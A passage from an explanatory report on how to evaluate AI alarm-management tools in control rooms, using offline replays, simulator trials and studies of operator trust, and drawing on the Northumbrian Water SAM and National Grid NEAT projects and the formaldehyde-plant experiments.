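alarm reduction = 1 − 10,000/40,000 = 75%

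miss rate = 4/200 = 2%

The first figure measures how much less there is to read, and the second measures safety. The reduction would be 75% whether the tool had buried none of the 200 important alarms or all of them. A supplier could also divide the four misses by all 40,000 alarms and truthfully advertise that the tool handled 99.99% of alarms correctly, even though it would bury about 16 important alarms a year.

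Comparing several methods on the same log shows what the extra reduction costs. The figures here are invented too.

| Method | Items shown | Alarm reduction | Buried, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging repeats with a fixed rule | 24,000 | 40% | 0 |
| AI tool | 10,000 | 75% | 4 |
| AI tool that shows protected alarms separately | 11,000 | 72.5% | 1 |

More than half of the advertised reduction in alarms comes from the fixed rule, which buries no important alarms. Protecting certain alarms lowers the reduction by 2.5 percentage points and keeps three of the four important alarms from being buried. A company that judged the tool on reduction alone would choose the version in the second row, which is the least safe.

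Missing four of the 200 alarms might still be an improvement, because operators can miss alarms in the old list too. Perhaps they responded too late to ten of the 200 when they had all 40,000 to deal with. But the replay can't show that operators using the tool would have handled the other 196 in time, and the four may be alarms that they used to catch. Evaluators should therefore review each miss, noting what would have followed from it and whether the operators on duty had responded to the alarm. A buried alarm about undisinfected water, for example, is much more serious than one from a tank with six hours of spare capacity.

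### What a test with no misses can prove

Now suppose the tool buries none of the 200. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because the test may have been lucky. If the tool misses a fraction *p* of important alarms, and each case is independent, the chance of getting through *n* cases without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest miss rate that remains reasonably believable is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

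p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a tool misses nothing in a test of n important alarms, its miss rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 200 alarms, that limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. The test can't rule out lower miss rates. At 200 important alarms a quarter, a rate of 1.5% would mean an average of three misses every quarter.

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 cases without a miss. At this company, that is 15 quarters of alarms, or nearly four years. An offline trial of reasonable length therefore cannot prove that a tool is safe enough to hide alarms without further protection. This is a good reason to keep the protected-alarm rule outside the learned software.

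The true limit is usually higher than the one the rule gives, because alarms come in clusters. If the 200 important alarms came from 30 incidents, and the tool tends to handle all the alarms in an incident equally well or badly, the test has closer to 30 independent cases. The limit then rises from 1.5% to about 10%.

The problem is worse for rare emergencies. If only six of the 200 alarms concerned disinfection and the tool showed them all, its miss rate for disinfection alarms could still be as high as 39%. This figure comes from the exact formula because the rule of three is too rough for such small numbers. If the three months contained no serious contamination, the trial provides no evidence of how the tool would handle it.

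Evaluators can add older emergencies to the test or borrow logs from other companies. They can also copy a real chlorine alarm into every alarm flood from the past year and check whether the tool ever hides it. This test finds systematic faults with little effort. But hundreds of copies aren't hundreds of independent cases, because the inserted alarm is the same each time and a real contamination event would probably raise other alarms too.

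Some developers go further and generate whole alarm logs. Australia's science agency CSIRO, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) began their work for grid control rooms with 5.8 million synthetic alarms, then moved on to real alarm data. Later prototypes used a classifier and language models. Synthetic alarms are useful at the start because their makers know the true cause of each one, so the labels are not in dispute. But even 5.8 million of them can't be used with the rule of three to bound a tool's failure rate on a real grid. The alarms reflect the generator's assumptions about how faults spread, and a tool can learn those assumptions perfectly and still fail on a sensor fault that nobody thought to include. The developers therefore needed to move to real data, whatever the results on the synthetic set.

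### Smart Alarm Management at Northumbrian Water

The 75% in the invented example matches a real claim. Northumbrian Water serves 2.7 million customers in north-east England from one control centre. According to Softwire, each operator there usually receives 45 alarms an hour, but this can rise to 200. That is about 33 every ten minutes, more than three times the threshold for an alarm flood. The load is more than double what the same two-person team handled over 20 years ago, because regulators now require more monitoring and the company has installed more sensors to provide it.

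Softwire and Northumbrian Water are developing a tool called Smart Alarm Management (SAM). Machine learning groups alarms by root cause and ranks them, then generative AI gathers related information and recommends an action. An event that once appeared as 20 alarms could appear as one item. Softwire reports that clustering reduced alarm volume by 75% in a proof of concept on real Northumbrian Water data. Northumbrian Water's announcement gives the same figure, but in a quotation from Softwire's client director, so both accounts rely on the supplier's claim.

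A 75% reduction means that each item groups four alarms on average. If the reduction were even, 45 alarms an hour would become about 11 items, still nearly twice the target of six alarms an hour. A peak of 200 alarms an hour would become 50 items, or about eight every ten minutes, just under the flood threshold. The reduction might be larger in a real flood, because more of the alarms share a cause. These reductions would be worthwhile for operators if the alarms are grouped correctly.

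Neither account gives the number of misses, the length of the recording or the method SAM was compared against. So we can't tell from the 75% reduction whether clustering hid an important alarm, or how much of the reduction came from chattering alarms that a fixed rule could have merged. The figure also covers only the grouping, so SAM's root causes and recommended actions need separate tests. Shortening a list of recorded alarms also didn't make any operator faster. The proof of concept did establish that alarms in a real water network overlap enough for clustering to be worth pursuing, which is useful to know before paying for full development.

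The result supported a bid to the innovation fund run by Ofwat, the economic regulator for water companies in England and Wales. Water Online's *Water-Purifying Mushrooms, 3D Printed Infrastructure And AI-Enabled Microphones To Monitor River Life* (2026) lists SAM among 19 projects that shared £58 million in the sixth Water Breakthrough Challenge, announced on 19 May 2026. Water Online's full list of winners gives SAM's award as £1,661,838, which Northumbrian Water rounds to £1.6m and Softwire to £1.7m.

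Northumbrian Water leads the project, with Softwire, Wessex Water, Anglian Water and EEMUA as partners. The two other water companies could make the testing much stronger, because a tool built around one company's alarms may rely on that company's naming habits or network map. A replay on Wessex or Anglian logs would expose this reliance, which a test on three held-back months from Northumbrian Water wouldn't. The project also plans standard guidelines for alarm management across the water sector, which could usefully require suppliers to publish a miss rate next to every reduction in alarms.

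The published plan is to develop SAM and then deploy it. Softwire's account goes from the proof of concept to full development and does not mention a simulator trial or shadow running, although a short public description might well omit them. Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* has since reported that the project reached three major milestones and moved "a step closer" to helping utilities.

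### National Grid's NEAT dashboard

National Grid Electricity Distribution, which runs local power networks in Britain, published a much fuller account of its trial. Between October 2020 and June 2023, it built and tested a dashboard called Network Event and Alarm Transparency (NEAT). The company had installed two new kinds of automatic system, one that limits generators' output when the network is constrained and one that optimises voltage. When either failed, its alarms gave engineers too little context to find the cause. NEAT combined those alarms with records from PowerOn, the company's main control system, and from its asset register. The dashboard was meant for the engineers who support these systems, while control engineers on duty would keep using PowerOn.

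Harmonic, one of two contractors, had already built a tool for the New Zealand grid company Transpower in 2015 to analyse noisy alarms, and another for AusNet in Australia in 2019 to deal with alarm floods in the bushfire season, according to webinar slides from National Grid (2023).

NEAT ran for 12 weeks from late November 2022 without live connections, importing files of recorded data once a day. Begg and Riddell (2023), in *Network Event & Alarm Transparency (NEAT) WP5 D1 Trials & Analysis Report*, count 37 issues raised by the tool:

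- 16 came from PowerOn, 12 from the systems that limit generators and nine from the voltage system.
- 19 concerned unusually high numbers of alarms, 12 concerned failures and six concerned communications.

Three sites accounted for about 74% of the events that NEAT could link to a site. A simple count of alarms per site would probably have identified these sites, and repairing their equipment could remove most of the events.

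The nine voltage issues came from a replay, because National Grid had switched the voltage system off before the trial to save its licence fees. Begg and Riddell conclude that NEAT would have detected such events if the system had been running. Begg (2023) explains in *Network Event & Alarm Transparency (NEAT) NIA Closedown Report* that the team replayed issues it had identified two years earlier, while developing NEAT. The replay showed that the software could still process those issues, but it gives limited support for the conclusion because it didn't test NEAT on events its developers had never seen. Even nine detections out of nine on new events would have been compatible with a miss rate of about 28%.

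The replay also gave NEAT less information than it would have had in live use, because the team couldn't retrieve the asset and switching records that went with the alarms. A company that expects to run replays should save those records and the network map on the day the alarms occur.

Some of the most useful findings were about the data. On 9 December the project manager noticed that every alarm in one issue had occurred at exactly 12 minutes past the hour. She first suspected a scheduled process on another system, but a PowerOn expert later found that the code extracting the data had confused minutes with months. Alarms from November were therefore stamped 11 minutes past the hour, and alarms from December 12 minutes past. Nobody had noticed before because nobody had used the data in enough detail. The error would ruin any method that compares the order of alarms within a flood, and the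 software would give no warning.

Begg lists other faults in the extracts. Some timestamps used a 12-hour clock without marking a.m. or p.m., and misplaced separators moved data into the wrong columns. In November 2020 one type of device failed to register that its alarms had been acknowledged and added millions of records in a day, which overwhelmed the reporting system. The comment fields contained staff names and contact details, which the company had to remove before sending data to its contractors in New Zealand.

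The NEAT trial also did not properly test whether the tool's explanations were right. Nobody at National Grid yet had the job that the dashboard was designed for, so the project manager did most of the investigating. Six people, including her, reviewed the tool. One saw it in an hour's demonstration and another used it for four sessions of 15 minutes. Most found it easy to use, but the team had no independent record of the true causes, so it was hard to judge whether NEAT had supplied enough information to find a root cause. There were also too few events to check the tool's predictions of future failures, partly because the delayed trial fell in winter, when the network rarely needs to limit generators.

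Offline trials can still have practical problems. New security and hosting software, staff changes, COVID and a takeover delayed the trial, which began more than two years after the project started. Staff handled the largest data extracts by hand because running them automatically overnight might have interrupted other vital reports. The project cost £488,495, of which £340,594 went to the two contractors.

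National Grid decided to rebuild the functions of both new systems inside PowerOn, and Begg writes that the business case for fully rolling out NEAT had "diminished". He recommends another trial, this time with the telecoms team and in a region with more communication faults. He also suggests that the lack of a representative user may mean the project started too early, before the company had settled how it would support its new systems.

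## Simulator trials of workload and situation awareness

In a simulator trial, people use the tool to run a simulated plant that responds to their actions, whereas the recorded events in a replay stay the same whatever the tool displays. If they act sooner, they prevent some of the later alarms. If bad advice leads them to close the wrong valve, the plant's condition worsens, and evaluators can time how long they take to notice.

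A simulator also lets evaluators stage emergencies that the log doesn't contain, and give everyone the same one, with or without the tool. But simulator trials are much smaller than replays, because each fault can surprise a person only once. If 90 people handle three faults each, the trial produces 270 runs, while a replay can cover tens of thousands of alarms.

Evaluators measure operators' workload and situation awareness as well as the plant's condition. Workload is the mental demand of a task. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will follow. A decision aid could reduce both by sparing operators the work of going through the evidence. They would have less to do but may also understand less, which matters most when the aid is wrong.

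### Measuring workload and awareness

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that participants complete after a task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, their frustration and how badly they think they performed. The simplest version averages the six ratings, which can hide a large change in one of them. For example, if an operator gives ratings of 80, 10, 90, 70, 50 and 30 out of 100, the average is 55. If an alarm tool then cuts the time pressure from 90 to 60, the average falls only to 50, so evaluators should report the separate ratings too. Participants also rate the task from memory, and someone whose simulated plant has just shut down may remember it as harder than it felt at the time.

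The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate ten aspects of the situation and of their own attention, then combines them:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand covers how unstable, variable and complex the situation was. Supply covers how alert the person was and how much attention they had to give. With an understanding of 15, a demand of 12 and a supply of 18, the score is 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. If a tool makes the situation feel simpler and demand falls to 6, the score rises to 27, although the person understands no more than before. SART therefore partly measures workload. It also relies on people knowing what they missed, and an operator who never saw the chlorine alarm has no reason to give a low rating.

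The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) instead asks operators questions during the task, while their screens are still visible. An evaluator might ask which reservoir will run low first. A quick, correct answer shows that the operator knows the answer or can find it easily. But the question may point the operator to something they had overlooked, and a slow answer may only mean that they were busy.

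Eye-tracking glasses record where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. They can show that nobody looked at an alarm, but not whether someone who looked at it understood it. Pupils also respond to brightness as well as to effort. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, consider such equipment too intrusive for daily work. They prefer simulator logs, which record every click and control change without disturbing anyone, and which a real control room could also collect.

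Logs record what participants did but not their reasons, so the same action can be interpreted in opposite ways. Amazu and colleagues describe acknowledging many alarms as a sign that a participant has failed to pick out the critical one, but later interpret more acknowledgements in one group as better alarm management. Logs are also an imperfect guide to workload. Amazu and colleagues summarise research by Braarud and colleagues at a Halden simulator facility, in which software estimated workload from speech, alarms and use of the controls. The estimates were correct 61% of the time for crews and about 72% of the time when the researchers trained the software on a single operator.

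### The formaldehyde plant

Amazu and colleagues used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Their 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process, and had an average age of 25. The researchers split them into four groups of 23, each with one more form of help than the last:

- Group 1 had an unprioritised alarm list and paper procedures.
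- Group 2 also had alarm prioritisation, which filtered out non-critical alarms.
- Group 3 had prioritisation and read its procedures on screen.
- Group 4 had all of this and advice from an AI tool.

Every participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, so they had to switch to a slow-starting backup and hold back a pump in the meantime. The third fault was a cooling failure that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. Only a field worker could repair it, so participants had to control the reactor's temperature until the run ended at 18 minutes.

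Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe the AI tool. It uses an influence diagram, the extension of a Bayesian network that includes decisions and their value. For each possible action *a*, the software weighs the value of the result under each possible cause *h* by the probability of that cause, given the evidence:

expected value of *a* = sum over all *h* of [value of *a* if *h* is true × P(*h* | evidence)]

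Suppose the tank pressure is falling, with an 80% chance that the nitrogen supply has failed and a 20% chance that the sensor is wrong. If switching to the backup is worth 100 in the first case and 60 in the second, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. If waiting is worth 0 in the first case and 100 in the second, its expected value is 20, so the tool recommends switching. The diagram is dynamic, meaning it repeats over a series of time steps and can account for how the fault is developing.

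The diagram can give only a range for a control setting. A second program finds the exact value by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards while practising on the simulator. The tool shows that value only if it falls inside the diagram's range, and otherwise shows the range alone. This safeguard is sensible because the more transparent method limits the less transparent one.

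The advice appeared in an on-screen box with the probable cause and a shortened procedure, sometimes before the first alarm. The box blinked when the advice changed. Participants acknowledged the advice and then operated the controls themselves, so the tool was at level four on the ten-point scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, one level below software that acts once a person approves.

### What each kind of help changed

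Amazu and colleagues analysed 87 participants and compared each group with the one before it. Each p-value below is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the added help had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is under 0.05.

| Help added | Pressure control failure | Nitrogen supply failure | Cooling failure with alarm flood |
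|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm prioritisation | Fewer alarms (p = 0.033) | No significant change | Fewer errors (p = 0.034) |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response (p = 0.029) | Mixed change in performance (p = 0.045) | No significant change in errors (p = 0.555) |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery (both p < 0.001) | Faster reaction and recovery (both p < 0.001), safer consequences (p = 0.004) | No significant change in consequences (p = 0.276) or errors (p = 0.176) |

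In the two simpler scenarios, the AI group started to act sooner and brought the plant back to normal sooner, probably in large part because the AI warned them of faults before the alarms did. But errors did not differ significantly between the groups in either scenario, and in the first, almost everyone succeeded with or without the AI. Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical methods to look for predictors of errors, and reaction time was not a useful predictor in either.

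Faster reactions are still useful, because a water operator who restores pressure ten minutes sooner spares some customers an interruption. But a supplier who reports only faster reactions has not shown that the tool prevents failures.

The AI advice made no clear difference during the alarm flood, the scenario in which a control room would most want help, probably because people couldn't keep up with the advice. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed the same experiment with and without AI advice. They show that the best cooling setting moved up and down throughout the flood, so following the advice meant making constant, abrupt changes by hand. Participants had trouble doing this precisely while also handling the alarms. The researchers suggest either letting software make such adjustments or leaving people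 to manage without the advice. A less drastic remedy would be advice that changes only as often as a busy person can act on it.

Prioritisation on its own did better in the flood scenario. Fewer people in group 2 than in group 1 made an error, defined as letting the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. Group 2 also delayed overheating for longer (p = 0.002). This is a better result, because Amazu and colleagues define "response time" in this scenario as how long participants kept the reactor under control, although they count it as a slower response.

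The researchers also report lower accuracy with prioritisation (p = 0.008), but this result is too uncertain to count against prioritisation. They measured accuracy as the squared difference between a participant's control setting and the middle of the range in the written procedure, so a larger number means a worse setting. It isn't clear whether their "higher accuracy" for group 1 means a larger number or a better setting. They also replaced six missing accuracy values with zero, which on this scale is a perfect score.

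The most useful comparison for anyone deciding whether to buy an AI tool would be between group 4 and group 2, which had only a better alarm list and paper procedures. Amazu and colleagues did not test that difference directly, but they used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood.

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 22% | 31% |
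| 2. Prioritisation | 52% | 38% |
| 3. Prioritisation and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| 4. All of these and AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The models disagree about whether the AI group did best or worse than both groups that had prioritisation without it. Logistic regression estimates the chance of an error from a weighted sum of measurements:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here each *x* is a measurement, such as the number of alarms, and each *b* is its weight. The researchers gave the group a single weight, which suggests that they entered it as a number from one to four. If so, every added form of help must move the chance of success in the same direction, and the formula could hardly have shown prioritisation helping and AI advice then making things worse. The Bayesian network did not have this constraint, so its estimates are more informative, and they favour the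 simplest form of help.

### How much of this could be chance

Amazu and colleagues report 96 p-values and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the help had any effect, about 4.8 of these (0.05 × 96) would fall below 0.05 on average. Twenty-five did, so chance can't explain them all, but it could explain some.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

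0.05 / 96 = 0.0005

Eight results pass this stricter test, all for AI advice in the two simpler scenarios. In the first scenario, participants with AI advice reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and opened fewer procedures. In the second, they reacted, responded and recovered faster and performed better overall. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when measures overlap, as reaction and recovery times do, so these eight results are solid.

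The finding that prioritisation reduced errors in the flood does not meet the threshold. Its p-value of 0.034 would be too high even if the researchers had tested only the three changes in errors in that scenario, which would put the threshold at 0.017. There are other good reasons to think that clearing away unimportant alarms helps people in a flood, but this result is weak support for that claim.

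Small groups can also hide a real benefit. Suppose 8 of the 21 participants analysed in group 3 kept the reactor safe, which is close to the Bayesian network's estimate. About 15 of the 21 in the AI group would then have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test. An increase from 8 to 12 would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably have missed it. The p-value of 0.176 for errors therefore doesn't show that AI advice is useless in a flood.

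The number of participants also differs between accounts. Amazu and colleagues recruited 23 people for each of four groups and analysed data from 22, 23, 21 and 21. Abbas and colleagues report a total of 47 people in the two groups they compared, but list 23 without AI and 25 with it, which makes 48. These differences are small, but in groups of this size two or three people can change whether a borderline result is statistically significant.

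### Lower workload, and perhaps lower awareness

Abbas and colleagues compared the AI group with participants who had on-screen procedures but no AI. Averaged over the scenarios, the AI group rated its workload lower on the NASA-TLX and acted faster, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in the two groups. The AI group also scored lower on SART and SPAM, which measure situation awareness, so the advice may have left people with a poorer grasp of the situation.

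The results differed between scenarios, which the average does not show. In the alarm flood, the AI group's workload ratings rose and its accuracy fell. The advice reduced workload when workload was already lower. During a flood, another box to read and acknowledge may add to the operator's work, and some participants did rate the AI as an additional load.

The drop in awareness deserves attention but is not well established. Abbas and colleagues give no p-values for the differences between the groups in workload or awareness. They also write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased, but in their results and discussion that it fell. Mietkiewicz and colleagues, who tested the same tool on the same simulator, also report that awareness may fall as people come to depend on the advice. Their report supports the drop, but less strongly than an independent experiment would. *Analyzing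 State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Abbas analysis, contains another contradiction. In its results section, the group without AI performed better overall, but in its discussion and in the published version, the AI group did.

Abbas and colleagues also print an unusual formula for the SART scores, which sets understanding equal to demand minus supply. If they calculated the scores that way, a lower score would mean an easier task, and the AI group's result would not be evidence of poorer awareness. The formula is probably a misprint, because in the analysis by Amazu and colleagues, people with higher SART scores made fewer errors, as the usual formula would predict. But the interpretation of the main awareness result shouldn't depend on that guess, and the researchers could settle the question by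 publishing the understanding ratings separately.

The SPAM scores don't have this problem, but participants who faced more alarms tended to score higher. The AI group had fewer alarms, so its members may have scored lower partly because they had less reason to look around the plant. Looking around less may be a reasonable way for an operator to work. It becomes dangerous only if the advice is wrong or stops, and the experiment tested neither case. The researchers had trained the tool for these particular faults and treated its suggested settings as the best possible.

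The eye-tracking and body measurements are inconclusive. During critical alarms, the AI group looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedures. They held their gaze for longer, moved their eyes more slowly and had smaller pupils, which Abbas and colleagues interpret as a more focused, less demanding way of working. However, reading a box of text could produce some of the same eye movements. The group also had a lower pulse, which suggests less stress, but higher skin conductance, which usually suggests more.

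### Did participants trust the advice?

After all three scenarios, the AI group filled in a questionnaire about the tool. It covered how well the advice was explained, how much participants trusted the tool, how much it helped, how much work it added, whether the benefits were worth that work, and how important it was to check the advice against the written procedures. Two more questions covered the exact control values, including whether seeing them increased trust.

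Abbas and colleagues report how the questionnaire answers related to other measures, but not the average scores, so we can't tell from the results whether the group's trust in the tool was high or low. People who trusted it more tended to react faster. Trust may have made them quicker to act, or a run that went well may have made them trust the tool, and we can't distinguish the two with a questionnaire given at the end. People who found the advice easier to understand had higher SPAM scores, which is encouraging for tools that show the reasons for their advice.

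The link between trust and reaction time was among those that passed a corrected significance threshold of 0.0019, which corresponds to 26 tests. But comparing just 26 measures with one another takes 325 tests, which would call for a threshold of about 0.00015, so the correction may have been too lenient.

Evaluators should look at behaviour as well as questionnaires, because a trust score can be a poor guide to whether someone used the AI's advice. One participant, who had more industry experience than most, relied on the on-screen procedures instead of the advice and failed the task. Yet this person gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed the advice and recovered faster. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant believed, in hindsight, that the advice would have led to a better result.

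### Predicting errors from the logs

Amazu and colleagues also tested whether software could warn that an operator was about to fail. Their best model, a Bayesian network that allows for links between measurements, classified 89.5% of runs correctly but missed about one error in five. Always predicting success would have been correct for about 72% of the runs in its tests.

Its strongest predictor was the number of alarms, counted over the whole scenario. A reactor that overheats sets off more alarms, so the count partly reflects the failure that the model is supposed to predict. This is a form of data leakage, like showing a tool how long an alarm lasted when testing it on replayed data. To test whether a model can warn of a failure in advance, evaluators would have to stop the count at, say, five minutes and predict the outcome from there. They should also keep all of one person's runs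 together in either the training or the test data. The researchers split the data at random, so a model could have learned from someone's first two runs before being tested on the third.

When Amazu and colleagues added the questionnaires, a low SART score was a strong predictor of error and a high NASA-TLX score a weaker one. But participants gave these ratings after each scenario, so their errors may have affected the scores. Someone who has just watched a reactor overheat is likely to report a poor understanding and a hard task.

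Abbas and colleagues instead used a hidden Markov model, which uses the logs to infer an underlying state that can't be observed directly. It reached 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood and often signalled trouble well before the failure. It used second-by-second data, which suits live warnings better than totals for the whole run. However, the researchers decided which of its three states meant "failure" by comparing them with the participants who had failed, so the method needs testing on new people before anyone relies on its warnings.

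### From students to working operators

Results from students may overstate or understate the benefit of AI advice in a control room. The advice may have helped students by supplying knowledge that experienced operators already have, in which case operators would benefit less. But experienced operators might also spot bad advice sooner, or have more attention to spare for using good advice during an alarm flood. Participants in the comparison by Abbas and colleagues rated their familiarity with control rooms at only 2 out of 5 on average. In the AI group, those with more industry experience tended to prefer the written procedures, although the researchers give only six people as examples.

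The setting was also artificial. Each fault began 60 seconds into a run of 15 to 18 minutes, so participants were waiting for it, whereas a night-shift operator may have had six quiet hours before the first alarm.

Nuclear research has also used students in place of operators. Hsieh and colleagues (2012), whose experiment Abbas and colleagues summarise, tested an aid that helps operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. Among 32 graduate students, the aid cut errors and decision time by 25% each and reduced workload. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the experiment didn't measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether the students understood the situation less well when they used the aid.

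An older study of air traffic control offers a better model for a trial. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), by Metzger and Parasuraman, describes two simulator experiments in which experienced controllers used an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. In the first, the aid was always right, and the controllers performed better and had a lower workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. The formaldehyde trial resembles the first experiment, which could not reveal this risk. The aid predates today's AI tools, so the size of these effects may not carry over.

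The water company could run a similar trial with 12 of its own operators. Each would handle two alarm floods of similar difficulty, one with the tool and one without, and half would start with the tool. Comparing each operator's ratings with and without the tool reduces the effect of some people rating workload higher than others. Each fault should start after an unpredictable wait so operators can't prepare for it.

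At least one flood should contain a mistake by the tool. The evaluators could put Eastfield's low-chlorine alarm inside the Hillside pump group and time how long each operator takes to find it. If several never find it, the company has learned something no replay could show and can change the screen before anyone uses the tool on a live network. If all 12 find it in time, the result is reassuring, but up to 22% of operators might still overlook the alarm, by the same formula that applies to a replay with no misses.

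## When operators follow, check or ignore the advice

Trust scores can be a poor guide to whether operators follow a tool's advice, check it against other evidence or ignore it, as in the formaldehyde trial. Their response matters most in the few cases where the tool is wrong, because only a person can then prevent the harm.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could suffer if the help fails.

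Reliance on an alarm tool is behaviour, such as sending the crew it recommends or leaving an alarm unread because the tool ranked it low. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other things affect it too. Lee and See point out that operators may trust automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. An operator with 30 alarms waiting may also follow advice from a tool they distrust because they have no time to do anything else.

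Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation misuse and the neglect of useful automation disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. When an automatic navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their potential benefits.

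Appropriate reliance means using a tool where it improves the result, and checking or overruling it elsewhere. An operator's trust has to match what the tool can do, which Lee and See call calibration. It also has to be specific to the function and the situation. At the invented water company, an operator might reasonably trust the tool to group the alarms from a failed pump, but check its suggested cause if a crew has been moving valves nearby. An operator who trusted or distrusted the tool as a whole would get one of these wrong. An average trust score can't show whether operators make such distinctions.

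### Why an accurate tool can still cry wolf

Suppose a tool assesses 100,000 events, 1% of which are critical, and raises an alert for each one it classifies as needing action. It detects 95% of the critical events and raises a false alert for 5% of the others.

| | Critical events | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alert | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| Tool stays silent | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
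| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

share of alerts that are real = 950 / (950 + 4,950) = 16%

The tool classifies 95% of events correctly, but about five in six of its alerts are false. There are 99 harmless events for every critical one, so even a small error rate on harmless events produces many false alerts. Catching all 1,000 critical events would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the error rate on harmless events from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%.

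*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that car makers face the same problem with collision warnings because collisions are rare. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They add that designers often fail to consider how rare the event is when deciding how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer misses.

People may stop responding to alarms after enough false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied it in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. Participants did several tasks at once, and an alarm system helped with one of them. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. When participants couldn't check the alarms and half or fewer were real, most left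 a significant number unanswered.

One strategy researchers have observed is probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be real. With the tool in the table, an operator who did this by choosing alerts at random would act on 16% of them, and so respond to only about 153 of the 950 real ones.

Letting participants check alarms against the underlying data greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. This is encouraging for control rooms, where operators can usually look at the flows and pressures behind an alert. The effort a check took made no difference to the improvement, but the number of other tasks participants had did, and operators have many other tasks during an alarm flood.

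### False alerts and misses

Developers can usually reduce false alerts by making the tool less sensitive, but it will then miss more critical events. Knowing which error reduces operators' reliance more would help them. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that compared the two. When the share of alarms that were real fell from 90% to 70%, people followed alarms without checking about 25% less often. Their unchecked reliance on the system's silence fell by the same amount when the share of silences that were correct fell only from 98% to 93%.

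Schuler infers from this that people were more sensitive to misses. But both error rates had roughly tripled, with false alarms rising from 10% to 30% of alarms and misses from 2% to 7% of silences. If people respond to the proportional increase in errors, the two kinds of error had a similar effect. Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether frequent false alarms also make people doubt the system when it is silent.

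False alerts probably affect control room operators' reliance on the tool more than missed events do, regardless of the laboratory results. Participants in Schuler's experiments learned from feedback after each decision. In a control room, an operator finds out quickly that a crew has been sent to a healthy pump, but may not hear about a missed event for days, if at all.

### Is an aid that is less than 70% reliable worse than none?

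In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments and concluded that people do better with no aid than with one that is right less than about 70% of the time. People could have ignored a poor aid, so the harm must have come from using it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

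The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to test the claim because it was deciding whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more of its controllers. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 12 studies and estimated that aids begin to help at 65% accuracy, which is close to the original figure. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the data are compatible with an aid being useful even if it is wrong more often than right.

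The percentage also depends on which events evaluators count. The tool in the table is correct on 95% of all events. If evaluators leave out the 94,050 events for which it correctly stayed silent, it is correct on only 950 of the remaining 5,950, or 16%. If they count correct silences, software that never raised an alert would score 99% on the same events. Rein and colleagues found that the aircraft software comfortably passed the threshold when they counted a large set of correct silences and failed when they counted none.

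A 70% pass mark is therefore not much use to a company choosing an alarm tool. The share of alerts that are real would mean more to operators, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between that share and the benefit of an aid. The company would learn more by comparing its own operators' results with and without the tool.

### Does a human check make an imperfect tool safe?

People often defend an imperfect tool on the grounds that a person checks it. The tool misses a few critical events, the operator catches most of those, and harm follows only if both fail:

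P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(operator misses, given that the tool has missed)

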